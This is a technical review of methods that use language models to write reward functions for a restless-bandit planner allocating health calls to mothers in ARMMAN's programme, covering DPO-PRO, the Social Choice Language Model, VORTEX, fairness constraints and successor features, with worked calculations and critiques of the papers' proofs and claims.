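Some requests sound precise but are ambiguous. "Low-income and older mothers", for example, can mean women who are both or women who are either. Across the 12 requests with several facts, generated rewards that contained all the right facts scored between 0.62 and 0.90 on a separate measure of whether they combined them correctly. The reference used for scoring is also only one reading of the request. To represent women who "likely work early in the morning and late at night", Behari and colleagues favoured those who asked for calls between 8:30 and 10:30 in the morning or in the early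 afternoon, but they could reasonably have chosen other times.

A simple safeguard would be to show the manager, before any simulation, how many enrolled women each reading favours and what they have in common. Someone who wanted to help women with shared phones would notice if the favoured women were mostly in their twenties. The tests also used only English, and Behari and colleagues note that Indian languages would need separate tests.

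### Can the language model find the right weights?

Behari and colleagues prove that a language model could in principle tune the weights once it has the right facts. Their proof covers a search in which each weight takes a value from a fixed list, such as 0.01, 0.1, 1, 10 and 100. The search starts with every weight at the lowest value and raises one weight at a time for as long as the results improve. They show that a transformer, the type of neural network behind language models, can carry out this search and find the best combination of listed values. The number of trials grows in proportion to the number of weights times the number of listed values, which is far smaller than the number of possible combinations.

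The proof assumes monotonicity, which means that moving the weights closer to their true values never lowers the language model's rating of the results. Formally, let w* be the true weights, and let V(u) be the model's rating of the state-feature distribution that the weights u lead to. If every weight in v is at least as close to its value in w* as the matching weight in u, then V(v) ≥ V(u).

This conflicts with the scaling rule. Take w* = (0.1, 2), the reference weights for everyone and for the favoured group's extra. Multiplying both by 100 gives (10, 200), which multiplies every index by 100 and leaves the call list unchanged. So V(10, 200) = V(0.1, 2). Now take (1, 1), which makes the favoured group count double. It is closer to w* than (10, 200) is in both places, with gaps of 0.9 and 1 compared with 9.9 and 198. Monotonicity then requires

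V(1, 1) ≥ V(10, 200) = V(0.1, 2).

Counting the group double would have to be as good as counting it 21 times. But if B is in the group, she gets the call under (0.1, 2) and A gets it under (1, 1). The same argument works for any other positive weights, because w* can always be scaled up until it is further away than they are. **The assumption can hold only if the weights make no difference to the rating, and then there is nothing to search for.**

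One could repair this by fixing the weight for everyone at 1 and searching only for the extra weight. The search could still get stuck, because it moves on as soon as a step brings no improvement. If B's extra weight rises from 0.01 to 0.1, A still gets the call, so the search would stop far below the 1.4 that B needs. With thousands of mothers, there would be fewer ranges where changing the weight has no effect, but they would still occur if the planner gives whole clusters the same index.

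The proof shows that a suitable transformer exists, not that Gemini Pro works this way, and in the experiments Gemini Pro tried only four candidates per request. Its good scores are better explained by the worked example in the prompt and by the fact that the exact weights matter little once the right group has a much larger weight than the rest.

### Replacing the trained policies with indices

Verma, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) found in *PRIORITY2REWARD* that training a policy for every candidate reward became impractical with more than a few hundred mothers. Their demonstration keeps the language model but computes Whittle indices instead of training networks. It covers 2,100 mothers and 210 calls a week, and can run each of the four candidate rewards per request through ten simulations of a 12-week programme.

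The tool also stores indices for reuse. Two different lines of code can still give most mothers the same reward, and those mothers' indices are then the same too. Verma and colleagues report that these two changes together made the search about five times faster.

The process could be even faster for rewards of this kind, because the scaling rule would let the software compute the default indices once and multiply them to get the indices for any later candidate. Most of the remaining time would go to running the simulations and waiting for the language model to answer.

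PRIORITY2REWARD is designed for health workers, who type a preference and then see how calls and engagement would divide among groups. It shows the same figures for the default reward alongside, which the Decision-Language Model's tables do not. This is an improvement, because a share of 31.7% is hard to interpret without knowing the share under the default. So far the tool has run only on simulated call programmes. Verma and colleagues describe steering by language model as research that followed from SAHELI, which did not use such steering.

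### Training a small model in advance

Each of these searches needs a capable language model when the goal changes. In *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization*, Kim, Verma and colleagues (2025) proposed a method called DPO-PRO, which fine-tunes a small open model beforehand so that it writes a good reward at the first attempt. An organisation can run this model on its own computers. A later paper, *Preference Robustness for DPO with Applications to Public Health*, tests DPO-PRO on 2,100 mothers served by ARMMAN, with 210 calls a week.

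The training data consist of pairs of reward functions, each with a judgement of which is better. OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini wrote 20 candidate rewards for each of 190 requests, and the researchers simulated the calls each reward would lead to. They drew 50 pairs per request and, for each pair, asked GPT-4o-mini ten times which set of results fitted the request better. This gave 9,500 pairs, each with a vote such as 6 to 4. The researchers didn't have people label the pairs because that would have been expensive.

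Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a language model on such pairs. Call the two reward functions y1 and y2. Let L(y) be the logarithm of how much more likely the model is to write y than it was before fine-tuning, and let

h = β(L(y1) − L(y2)),

where β is a positive constant. A positive h means that training has shifted the model towards y1. The function σ(h) = 1 / (1 + e^(−h)) turns this into a probability that y1 is better, as implied by the model. If q is the share of votes for y1, training tries to minimise

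loss = q ℓ1 + (1 − q) ℓ2, where ℓ1 = −log σ(h) and ℓ2 = −log(1 − σ(h)).

For a single pair, the loss is lowest when σ(h) = q, so a 6 to 4 vote would teach the model a mild preference for y1.

But the judge may have been wrong, and a 6 to 4 vote could easily have gone the other way. DPO-PRO therefore replaces q with the least favourable value p within a certain distance of it. The allowed distance depends on a number ρ, the radius:

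(p − q)² / (q(1 − q)) ≤ ρ.

So p can lie anywhere between q − √(ρq(1 − q)) and q + √(ρq(1 − q)), as long as it stays between 0 and 1. The loss with p in place of q is ℓ2 + p(ℓ1 − ℓ2), which is linear in p, so its maximum is at one end of the range. The worst p is the upper end if the model currently leans towards y2, because ℓ1 is then the larger loss, and the lower end if it leans towards y1.

With q = 0.6 and ρ = 0.1, the square root is √(0.1 × 0.6 × 0.4) = √0.024, or about 0.155. If the model favours y2, the worst p is 0.755, and training pushes the model towards y1. If it favours y1, the worst p is 0.445, and because this target is below one half, training pushes the model back towards y2. Training therefore settles at σ(h) = 0.5, and the model learns nothing from this pair, but a clearer vote would still have an effect.

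| Votes for y1 | Plain DPO learns | DPO-PRO, ρ = 0.1 | DPO-PRO, ρ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 of 10 | 0.60 | 0.50 (nothing) | 0.50 (nothing) |
| 7 of 10 | 0.70 | 0.56 | 0.50 (nothing) |
| 8 of 10 | 0.80 | 0.67 | 0.58 |
| 9 of 10 | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.74 |
| 10 of 10 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The method takes little computation, since the worst p comes from a formula, and ignoring close votes seems sensible. But it does not help when the judge is consistently wrong. If GPT-4o-mini misreads a request the same way ten times, q is 1, the square root is zero and the method treats the mistake as certain. Language models often repeat their misreadings, and the request about technical challenges could produce a unanimous wrong answer.

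### Is it "comparable"?

In the later paper's abstract, the researchers describe DPO-PRO's performance as "comparable" to the Decision-Language Model's. They fine-tuned Phi-3 Mini, a small Microsoft model, with DPO-PRO and ran the Decision-Language Model with the much larger Gemini 2.0. They measured the total each resulting policy earned under the reference rewards, and used GPT-4o-mini to judge how often the policy beat one based on the preferred reward in the evaluation data.

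| Method | Reference reward | With added label noise | Win rate | With added label noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision-Language Model | 6,073 | not applicable | 24.8% | not applicable |
| Plain DPO | 5,465 | 5,707 | 15.4% | 13.8% |
| DPO-PRO, ρ = 0.1 | 5,678 | 5,808 | 17.7% | 14.4% |
| DPO-PRO, ρ = 0.3 | 5,797 | 5,905 | 15.7% | 17.8% |

Without added noise, the best DPO-PRO version on the reference reward earned 5,797, 4.5% less than the Decision-Language Model's 6,073. This gap may matter more than the percentage suggests, because most of the total probably comes from mothers who would have listened without a call, and even a good planner can change only the small remainder. The paper doesn't report totals for the default reward or for making no calls, which would show how large that remainder is.

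The other rows allow a rough comparison. DPO-PRO beats plain DPO by 332 points and trails the Decision-Language Model by 276, closing about 55% of the gap between them. The researchers count the gain over plain DPO as a success, but if that gain matters, the remaining 276-point shortfall does too.

The same version had a win rate of 15.7%, against 24.8% for the Decision-Language Model, which won more than one and a half times as often. "Comparable" therefore overstates DPO-PRO's performance. DPO-PRO needs less computation but gave worse results, and the body of the paper acknowledges that all versions of DPO-PRO scored below the Decision-Language Model on both measures.

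All the win rates are low, including the Decision-Language Model's. They are win rates against a policy based on a reward that GPT-4o-mini had written and later preferred in a comparison of simulated results. GPT-4o-mini also judged the wins, which may have favoured its own reward. Still, the low rates suggest that writing 20 candidate rewards and simulating them all is a strong method in itself, and with Whittle indices it need not take long.

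The comparison also changes both the language model and the method. Gemini 2.0 might have beaten Phi-3 Mini without any search, and a larger open model might have matched Gemini's results after fine-tuning.

DPO-PRO's advantage over plain DPO isn't stable either. In a similar earlier test that Kim and colleagues ran with Llama 3, an open model from Meta, plain DPO won 55.0% of its comparisons without added noise and DPO-PRO only 35.3%. When they deliberately corrupted the labels, plain DPO won 45.0% and DPO-PRO 63.9%. In the later test, every method scored higher under the reference rewards after the researchers corrupted the labels. They suggest that the original labels were already very noisy, and that the extra noise kept the model from learning accidental patterns. If so, better labels may help more than a better way of handling bad ones. A few hundred judgements from ARMMAN's staff would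 be a good start.

The example rewards in both papers raise a more basic question. For the request "Prioritize midday calls and NGO-registered users", plain DPO produced a reward with extra terms for two time slots. DPO-PRO produced

s + 3 × (12:30 to 3 pm and NGO-registered).

The researchers present this as the more cautious reading because it covers only one slot. As printed, though, the 3 is not multiplied by s. A woman in the favoured group gets 3 when she is silent and 4 when she is engaged, while other women get 0 and 1. Being engaged adds 1 for everyone, so every index is the same as under the default reward and the call list doesn't change. The same is true of the plain DPO version.

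The printed formulas may simplify the code, but a language model could easily make this mistake, because the reward looks reasonable and increases with engagement, as the Decision-Language Model's prompt requires. Software can catch the mistake by computing R(1) − R(0) for every mother and warning the manager if the gap is the same for all of them.

### Cost and privacy

DPO-PRO's main advantage is speed when the goal changes. The Decision-Language Model takes longer the more mothers there are, because it simulates the programme for each candidate reward. The model fine-tuned with DPO-PRO writes one reward without simulation, so its running time doesn't depend on the number of mothers.

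That figure covers only the writing. The planner still has to re-rank the mothers, and the programme should simulate the new list before using it. If it does, the only time saved is the difference between simulating one candidate and simulating a few. An extra hour of computing hardly matters when changes come months apart, as most of the documented ones did. Speed matters more if many health workers use the tool every day.

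The other advantage is that a charity can run a small open model on its own computers, without sending anything to an outside company. This helps organisations with strict data rules, although the Decision-Language Model doesn't send individual records anyway. Its prompts contain the request, the names of the recorded facts and the percentage shares for each group. In a simulation of 48 mothers, those shares could reveal something about a woman who is the only member of her group, but the risk is much smaller with thousands. A charity could also keep everything in house by running the whole search with an open model.

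### Tests with a current model

No one appears to have repeated the ARMMAN tests with a current language model. Today's models are much more capable than the first Gemini Pro or Phi-3 Mini and would probably pick the right facts more often. It is less clear that they would choose better weights, because a word like "slightly" doesn't specify the number the manager has in mind.

*Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill, 2026) provides the closest recent evidence. It used Gemini 3 to write rewards for setting pandemic lockdown rules, giving insulin to diabetes patients and driving on a highway, then checked whether each generated reward ranked 500 simulated histories in the same order as the true reward. Even with an extremely detailed description of the true reward, Gemini 3 often did no better than with no description. These rewards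 trade off several goals, so they are harder to write than a reward that simply favours one group, but many health programmes also have several goals.

Another response is not to write a reward at all. Trabelsi, Xiong and colleagues (2026) take this approach in *Health Facility Location in Ethiopia* to plan which health posts the government should upgrade. They argue that rewards written from language can distort a planner's underlying purpose, and that turning every piece of advice into a number is a bottleneck. Instead, a language model reads the experts' advice and changes how many upgrades each district gets, moving at most two upgrades per round. An ordinary algorithm then picks the exact sites and guarantees a minimum level of coverage.

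Two settings, α and β, control how much the advice can change the plan. The final plan must reach at least 1 − e^(−αβ) of the best possible coverage. This minimum is 63% when both settings are 1 and 22% when both are 0.5, so the lower settings leave more room for the advice. A call planner could similarly let the language model move a limited number of calls between groups, while the indices determine which women in each group are called. If the model misread the request, the error would then affect only those calls.

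Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues keep the reward but get the weights from comparisons. Two copies of the language model, one playing a stakeholder and the other a facilitator, first agree on a short list of things to measure. The software then generates pairs of imaginary outcomes that differ in at most two of these measures, to be judged on which is better. It picks the pairs whose ranking varies most across the weights still under consideration, so that each answer rules out as many of those weights as possible. Because the outcomes are imaginary, getting the weights doesn't require training a policy or running a simulation. The resulting rewards were closer to the true ones than those Gemini 3 wrote directly, whether the answers came from the true reward or from a language model that had read a description of the goal.

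At ARMMAN, a manager could answer the questions in person. One question might be a choice between two outcomes: 600 engaged weeks among the oldest mothers and 9,000 among everyone else, or 500 among the oldest and 9,300 among everyone else. A manager who picks the first gives up 300 weeks among everyone else to gain 100 among the oldest mothers, so they value an older mother's week at more than three times anyone else's. If the 9,300 is then raised to 9,600 and the manager switches to the second outcome, they value an older mother's week at less than six times anyone else's.

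## When a new priority takes help away from others

A manager who answers such questions is deciding how much some mothers should lose so that others can gain. This is unavoidable with a fixed budget, because every extra call to one mother means one fewer for someone else. The losses can take three forms.

Two favoured groups can compete. If a manager wants to favour both low-income mothers and older mothers, a call to a poor 20-year-old does not help the older group. A reward function can serve one group almost exclusively, at the other's expense.

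Favouring one group can take help away from people the request didn't mention. In *Balancing Act*, Verma, Boehmer and colleagues (2024) asked the Decision-Language Model to favour low-income mothers in a simulation based on ARMMAN's data. Low-income mothers listened more, but highly educated mothers listened less, which nobody had asked for.

The total benefit can fall when help moves to a new priority. By the figures used earlier, if one call moves from mother A to mother B, A loses 0.78 engaged weeks and B gains 0.33, a net loss of 0.45. That loss may be justified if B matters more to the programme, but the manager should know how large it is.

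### Choosing with a welfare function

Verma and colleagues found that the Decision-Language Model sometimes picked a reward even though another candidate was better for both favoured groups. Their alternative, the Social Choice Language Model, leaves the final choice to a fixed rule that the manager selects.

The language model first writes four candidate rewards in each of five rounds, which gives a pool of 20. This takes about ten minutes per request on a laptop. A scorer then rates every candidate against every clause of the request, a clause being one separate wish such as "favour older mothers". To do so, it has the language model find a reward function for that clause alone. It simulates the candidate's calls and works out s(R), the total they would earn under the single-clause reward. The score compares this with s(R*), the total under the default reward:

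score = (s(R) − s(R*)) / s(R*).

A score of 0.12 means the candidate does 12% better than the default on that clause. In a version that uses less compute, the language model rates each candidate from 1 to 5.

Finally, a welfare function combines each candidate's scores into one number, and the candidate with the highest number is selected. Suppose candidate X gains 30% on one clause and 2% on the other, while candidate Y gains 14% and 12%.

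| Welfare function | What it maximises | X | Y | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | Sum of the scores | 32 | 26 | X |
| Nash | Product of the scores | 60 | 168 | Y |
| Egalitarian | Smallest score | 2 | 12 | Y |

All three are versions of one formula for l scores:

f(s) = ((s1^p + … + sl^p) / l)^(1/p).

With p = 1 this is the average, which ranks candidates in the same order as the sum. As p approaches 0 it becomes the geometric mean, which ranks them in the same order as the product, and as p goes to minus infinity it becomes the smallest score. A lower p therefore protects the worst-scoring clause more. The manager can also weight some clauses more than others.

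The formula is defined only for positive scores, but a gain over the default can be negative. Because the Nash rule multiplies the scores, it can favor a candidate that harms both groups. A candidate that makes two groups 10% and 8% worse off has a product of 80, which beats X's 60. One repair is to add 1 to each score, so that a 30% gain becomes a ratio of 1.30. X's product is then 1.30 × 1.02 = 1.33 and Y's is 1.14 × 1.12 = 1.28, so the Nash rule switches from Y to X. For small gains, multiplying these ratios is almost the same as adding the gains, so the repaired rule behaves much like the utilitarian one. The two rules did perform almost identically in the tests, which would make sense if the software used ratios.

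Verma and colleagues also prove a limit on how much welfare can be lost because of inaccurate scores. If every measured score lies between α and 1/α times its true value, the chosen candidate's welfare is lower than the best available by at most a fraction 1 − α². With α = 0.9, scores can be off by about 10%, and the loss is at most 19%. At that accuracy, if the best candidate's smallest gain is 12%, the egalitarian rule will choose a candidate whose smallest gain is at least 9.7%.

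This guarantee is weaker than it looks. A simulation can easily measure a true gain of 1% as a loss of 1%, and no value of α allows for a change of sign. Using ratios avoids that problem, but taking 19% off a ratio of 1.12 gives 0.91, so the guarantee would permit a choice that makes the group 9% worse off than under the default.

### When a favoured group loses

The main test used 2,100 mothers, 210 calls a week and a 12-week programme. Verma and colleagues wrote 12 two-part requests, each favouring high or low levels of two of age, income and education, and ran each one on 15 simulated populations. ARMMAN's records supplied the mothers' characteristics and their behaviour without calls. Records of calls were scarce, so the researchers invented effects for them that depended on age, income and education.

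They measured how engagement changed relative to the default planner in the most extreme band of each characteristic, such as the lowest income band. The right-hand column below shows the result for whichever of the two favoured groups did worse.

| Method | Sum of both groups' changes | Change for the group that did worse |
|---|---|---|
| Decision-Language Model | +6.2% | −5.3% |
| Social Choice Language Model, utilitarian | +21.5% | +2.2% |
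| Social Choice Language Model, Nash | +20.6% | +2.1% |
| Social Choice Language Model, egalitarian | +11.5% | +2.1% |
| Utilitarian, with scores from 1 to 5 by the language model | +8.7% | −6.5% |

A manager who asked the Decision-Language Model to favour two groups would, on average, have left one of them worse off than before the request. Choosing by simulated scores fixed this, but choosing by the language model's own ratings did not.

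The egalitarian rule is disappointing here because it halved the combined gain without improving the result for the group that did worse. It mainly reduced the other group's average gain, from 19.3% to 9.4%.

One possible reason is that the scorer and the evaluation define the groups differently. The scorer depends on how the language model interprets "low income", while the evaluation counts only the lowest band. If the evaluation counts the two most extreme bands instead, the egalitarian rule does protect the weaker group, which gains 0.3% under that rule and loses 1.2% under the utilitarian rule.

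With three bands, the sum of changes is negative under every method: −0.4% under the egalitarian rule, −3.4% under the utilitarian rule and −8.7% for the Decision-Language Model. In one of the published simulations, the three lowest income bands account for 85% of all engagement. If the planner favours only the lowest band, most of the calls it moves have to come from the other two. A manager who thinks of all three as "low income" would then see these mothers lose help overall after asking for them to get more. Agreeing on the bands before computing a reward would help avoid this.

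### Protecting people outside the request

A manager can add clauses to protect other groups, for example by asking that the distribution of engagement across education levels stay the same. The scorer measures any change with the earth mover's distance, which is the least movement needed to turn one distribution into another. Moving engagement by two levels counts twice as much as moving the same amount by one.

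Verma and colleagues tested such clauses on the 12 two-part requests and six requests that favoured one group. They used the utilitarian rule.

| Method | Gain for favoured groups | Unintended shift |
|---|---|---|
| Decision-Language Model | 6.8% | 0.30 |
| Decision-Language Model, asked to avoid shifts | −0.3% | 0.28 |
| Social Choice Language Model | 13.1% | 0.32 |
| Social Choice Language Model, with no-shift clauses | 15.4% | 0.10 |

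For two-part requests, the gain is the sum of both groups' changes, so 15.4% corresponds to about 9% per favoured group. Asking the Decision-Language Model to avoid side effects eliminated its gain and barely reduced the shifts. Scoring the no-shift clauses separately reduced the shifts by two-thirds.

The gain also rose, from 13.1% to 15.4%, which is odd because extra clauses should compete with the original request. The extra clauses probably screen out mistakes. In one published example, the language model was asked to focus on young mothers but wrote a reward for women who had finished between six and nine years of school, because it had picked the wrong entry from the list of characteristics. Such a reward shifts engagement between education levels, so a no-shift clause for education gives it a low score. The scorer for "young mothers" might not penalize the mistake if the language model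 made the same error when it wrote the single-clause reward.

The increase could also be due to chance. Each gain has a standard error of about 0.9 percentage points, so if the two were independent, the 2.2-point difference would not be statistically significant. In a fully invented population, the gain rose only from 9.3% to 10.0%. The reduction in shifts is much clearer and appeared in both populations.

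The two kinds of score are also on different scales. The software rescales the no-shift scores so that the worst candidate gets 0 and the best gets 1, but a 15% gain for a favoured group scores only 0.15. If the software adds these numbers as the published formulas specify, a no-shift clause can easily outweigh the manager's actual request. The trade-off would be easier to control if the software rescaled all the scores in the same way or gave the clauses explicit weights.

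Total engagement fell below the default whichever method chose the reward, by 6.2% with the Decision-Language Model and 5.4% with the Social Choice Language Model. Adding a clause to maximise total engagement reduced the loss to 3.9%, but also reduced the favoured groups' gain from 13.1% to 8.9%. Adding the no-shift clauses as well left the loss about the same and raised the gain to 11.5%.

Real losses and gains would probably be smaller, because the invented calls in this test seem considerably more effective than the pilot trial's. At the pilot trial's rate, all the calls in a 12-week run would change only about 4% of the mothers' weeks in the programme.

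### Keeping the old reward and adding a bonus

Xiong and Tambe designed VORTEX to limit the loss of total benefit. It keeps the old reward function and adds a bonus for each call to a favoured mother. The bonus raises her index by the same amount. The language model sets six bonuses, one each for high and low income, high and low education, and older and younger mothers.

The planner computes a call policy with these bonuses, and software simulates it. The software calculates how much the total under the old reward and the favoured group's share of calls have changed since the previous round. It turns these changes into written advice, such as increasing the bonus for younger patients, and adds the advice to the language model's next prompt. Nobody has to specify in advance how much of the old reward to give up.

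Xiong and Tambe tested this on 800 simulated mothers, 100 of each of eight types. The planner had 400 calls a week, enough for half of the mothers, whereas the pilot trial could call about 3%. Low-income mothers got 22% of the calls under the old reward and 75% when the researchers favoured them. Over five rounds, VORTEX kept the total reward fairly stable, while the Decision-Language Model's results varied widely and its total reward once dropped sharply.

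The published transition probabilities make it possible to estimate what the move from 22% to 75% costs. In this invented population, calls generally work better for high-income mothers. Applying the index formulas without discounting gives these long-run averages:

| Mothers engaged in a typical week | Old reward | Low-income mothers favoured | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low income | 158 | 280 | +123 |
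| High income | 297 | 152 | −146 |
| All | 455 | 432 | −23 |

The total under the old reward falls by only 3%, from 433 to 419 a week, partly because the simulation counts a silent mother as 0.2. With no calls, 156 mothers would be engaged. Calls add 299 under the old reward and 276 when low-income mothers have priority, so the programme loses about 8% of what its calls achieve. This loss is the net result of a very large transfer, in which about six high-income mothers stop listening for every five low-income mothers who start.

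The same calculation suggests that the published prompt did not produce the 75%. The recommended bonuses in the prompt range from −0.02 to +0.02, so a call to a low-income mother could score at most 0.04 higher than a call to an otherwise identical high-income mother. That gap would raise the low-income share to about 36%. Reaching 75% requires a gap of about 0.1, so the researchers probably used larger bonuses for that result.

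### Does VORTEX converge?

Xiong and Tambe offer a proof that VORTEX converges to a point on the Pareto frontier between the old reward and the manager's preference. The proof describes each round as an update to the list of bonuses, R:

R(k+1) = R(k) + η(k) g(k).

Here g(k) is an estimate of the gradient, the direction in which a combination of the two goals rises fastest, and η(k) is a step size that shrinks over time. The crucial assumption is that the gradient estimates from the written feedback have little or no systematic error.

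The method does not guarantee this, because the language model writes six new numbers each round and no step size limits how far they move from the previous ones. For example, in the first round of a published log from a run favouring older mothers, the language model set a bonus of +0.02 for older mothers and −0.01 for younger ones. Older mothers got 53.3% of the calls, above the target of 50%. The software reported that the target had been met and, in the same message, recommended a larger bonus to reach it.

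In the second round, the language model returned the same six bonuses. The older mothers' share rose to 54.0% and the total reward fell from 8,511 to 8,497, but with identical bonuses these differences can only be noise. The software gave the same advice again. If the feedback had worked like a gradient, the bonus would have changed. The process may have got stuck at the top of the range the prompt suggests, and a process that has stopped changing has not necessarily reached the Pareto frontier. This is only one log, but it contradicts the assumption the proof depends on.

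The proof has other gaps. It assumes that the results change smoothly with the bonuses, but a ranked call list changes in jumps. One step also assumes that the whole problem is convex, so that any solution at least as good as those near it is the best overall, but the main list of assumptions omits this. The formula for a bonus's effect on the old reward also seems to be wrong. It equals the number of calls that the favoured group receives, so any bonus would increase the old reward. But an optimal planner with no bonus already earns as much of the old reward as possible.

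The bonus is still a sensible idea. With one favoured group, a programme only has to choose the size of the bonus. It could simulate seven or eight sizes and plot the old reward against the group's share of calls. The manager could then pick a point on the curve without needing a language model or a convergence proof.

### Guaranteeing everyone some calls

A bonus can shift calls towards a group, but it doesn't stop other people from losing all their calls. Even without a new priority, an index policy may leave many people without calls. *Efficient Resource Allocation with Fairness Constraints in Restless Multi-Armed Bandits* (Li and Varakantham, 2022) simulated 100 people competing for ten calls a round. After 1,000 rounds, almost half had never received one.

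Their solution sets a deadline by requiring that every person get at least η calls in any window of L rounds. The planner uses the ordinary ranking until somebody is about to miss the deadline, then gives that person the place of the lowest-ranked person on the list. Li and Varakantham prove that waiting until the last permitted round is optimal under conditions on the transition probabilities that make a call more valuable the longer the planner postpones it. The same rule can guarantee a minimum number of calls to a region instead of a person.

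The loss was small in the tests when the window was 30 rounds or longer, but large when it was 15. The 15-round test is impossible as printed, because calling 100 people twice takes 200 calls and the window has room for about 160. The software may have applied a looser rule. A programme should do this calculation before promising anything. In the pilot trial, reaching all 7,668 mothers in the planner's group once would have taken 34 weeks at 225 calls a week. A guarantee for each district or income band would be much easier to keep.

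The minimum that Herlihy and colleagues guarantee is a chance of a call, not a number of calls. Their method replaces the index with a fixed chance for each person in every round. For a mother with a weekly chance p, let

u = (1 − p) p01 + p a01 and v = (1 − p) p11 + p a11,

the chances that she is engaged next week if she is silent or engaged now. In the long run she is engaged for a share u / (1 − v + u) of the time. A 10% chance of a call each week raises this share from 25% to 33% for A, and from 20% to 24% for B. The method chooses everyone's p so as to maximise the sum of these shares within the budget.

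Each mother's chance of a call is the same whether or not she is listening that week. Ignoring this information reduced the benefit of calls by only about 2.6% in a simulation with no minimum chance of a call. Adding a minimum reduced the benefit more. With 100 people and 20 calls a round, a minimum chance of 5.6% preserved 88.7% of the benefit that an ordinary index policy achieved, and a minimum of 10% preserved 80.8%. Equal rotation preserved 57.0%.

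A minimum chance of a call also doesn't guarantee one. At 10% a week, 28% of people would get no call in 12 weeks. The minimum can't exceed the budget divided by the number of people, which would have been about 3% in the pilot. A simple alternative reserved enough calls to reach everyone once every 18 rounds, placed them at random within that period and gave out the rest by index. In the simulation, it preserved 90.8% of the benefit, slightly more than the comparable 5.6% minimum did. It hasn't been proven optimal, but "you will get a call within 18 weeks" is easier to explain to mothers and staff than a probability.

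Li and Varakantham (2022), in *Towards Soft Fairness in Restless Multi-Armed Bandits*, drop the minimum and draw names at random, favoring people whom a call helps more. If λ is the long-term value of calling someone instead of leaving her alone, her chance in each draw is proportional to e^(cλ). A larger c makes the selection closer to an ordinary ranking. With c = 2 and the earlier values of 0.78 for A and 0.33 for B, A is about 2.5 times as likely to be drawn as B. A woman who gains nothing from a call still has about a fifth of A's chance.

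In a test on simulated sleep apnoea patients, this lottery preserved 93% of the benefit of a planner that ignored fairness, but choosing patients completely at random preserved 79%. The patients were so similar that it hardly mattered whom the planner chose, so fairness was bound to reduce the benefit only slightly. This makes it hard to compare the lottery's result with Herlihy and colleagues' results, which seem worse.

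*Fairness of Exposure in Online Restless Multi-armed Bandits* proposes that a planner still learning the transition probabilities give people calls in proportion to their merit, defined through their long-run rewards. This could be the wrong kind of fairness for a charity, because a mother who listens without any calls may have high merit in this sense and need no help.

### Making outcomes more equal

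Equal numbers of calls do not produce equal results, so *Equitable Restless Multi-Armed Bandits* (Killian, Jain and colleagues, 2023) applies welfare functions to each group's outcome. In the paper's example, two groups share two units of help. The outcome for a group that receives b units is 2b + 1 for one group and 4(b + 1) for the other.

| Goal | Units for each group | Outcomes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
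| Highest total | 0 and 2 | 1 and 12 | 13 |
| Highest product (Nash) | 1 and 1 | 3 and 8 | 11 |
| Highest minimum (maximin) | 2 and 0 | 5 and 4 | 9 |

These rules resemble those in the Social Choice Language Model, but they compare levels of well-being, whereas Verma and colleagues compare gains over the default. The difference matters when groups start far apart. Suppose engagement rises by a tenth in two groups, from 80% to 88% in one and from 20% to 22% in the other. An egalitarian rule based on gains treats them as equally well served, but maximin applied to levels would direct the next call to the group at 22%. A programme that wants to reduce inequality therefore needs a rule based on levels. Comparing gains suits a manager who wants every part of a request to count.

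The maximin planner allocates the budget one call at a time, always to the group with the lowest expected outcome per person. It then uses a Whittle index to choose who in each group gets the calls. The planner can waste calls on a group that barely responds to them, because that group's expected outcome stays the lowest however many calls it gets. In one simulation, the waste grew with the budget.

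The Nash rule avoids most of that waste by giving the next call to the group whose outcome would rise by the largest percentage. But this favours small groups, because an extra engaged week is a 10% improvement for a group with ten engaged weeks and only 1% for a group with 100. Dividing by group size doesn't help, because it leaves the percentages unchanged. Killian and colleagues instead add copies of members to the smaller groups until all groups are the same size, divide the budget, and then scale each group's share back to its real size.

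They tested both rules on a simulated maternal health programme with 200 mothers and 60 calls a round. Outcomes became two to four times more equal across groups by the Gini index, and total reward fell by at most 15%. That total includes engagement that would have happened without any calls. Herlihy and colleagues, and Li and Varakantham in their sleep apnoea test, subtract the no-call result first, so their percentages are more useful to a programme deciding how much reward to give up for fairness.

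## Preparing policies in advance for priorities not yet known

The methods described so far start work on a new priority only once somebody has stated it. A programme could instead do most of the computing beforehand. It could work out a range of policies, each a complete rule for whom to call in every situation, and record what each achieves. When the priority changed, it would only have to look up or combine the results. (*Preference Robustness for DPO with Applications to Public Health* also moves work forward, but what it prepares is the language model that translates a request, not the policy.)

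### Recording what a policy achieves

Barreto, Dabney and colleagues (2016), in *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, start from a reward that is a weighted sum of features, meaning quantities the software can measure each week. With two groups of mothers, the features could be φ1(t) and φ2(t), the numbers engaged in each group in week t. If the groups have weights w1 and w2, the total value of a policy is

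E[Σ b^t (w1 φ1(t) + w2 φ2(t))] = w1 ψ1 + w2 ψ2, where ψ1 = E[Σ b^t φ1(t)],

and ψ2 is the same sum for the second group. E means the expected value, and the sums run over all future weeks. The weights come out of the sum because they are the same every week. Barreto and colleagues call ψ1 and ψ2 successor features. They depend on the policy and on how mothers behave, but not on the weights. A programme that has stored them can therefore find a policy's value under any new weights by multiplying and adding.

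Suppose each group has just one mother, A and B from the earlier examples, and staff can make one call a week. Take a silent mother whose chance of being engaged next week is always u when she is silent and v when she is engaged. The value equations give

ψ = bu / ((1 − b)(1 − b(v − u))).

If staff call A every week, u is 0.5 and v is 0.8, so ψ is 0.45 / 0.073, or 6.16 discounted weeks of engagement. If they never call her, ψ is 1.96. The table gives the results for two simple policies when both mothers start silent and A's weight is 1.

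| Stored policy | A's engaged weeks | B's engaged weeks | Value if B's weight is 1 | Value if it is 2 | Value if it is 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always call A | 6.16 | 1.64 | 7.80 | 9.44 | 11.07 |
| Always call B | 1.96 | 4.22 | 6.18 | 10.39 | 14.61 |

The better stored policy changes once B's weight passes about 1.63. Finding this out requires no new training or simulation.

### Combining stored policies

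Neither policy is good, because both keep scheduling calls to a mother who is already listening. Barreto and colleagues use generalised policy improvement to get better decisions from such policies. For every stored policy, the software calculates the value of taking each possible action this week and following that policy afterwards. It takes the action with the highest value under any stored policy, and repeats the calculation next week.

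With B's weight at 2 and both mothers silent, there are four combinations:

| This week's call | Always call A afterwards | Always call B afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| A | 9.44 | 10.61 |
| B | 9.60 | 10.39 |

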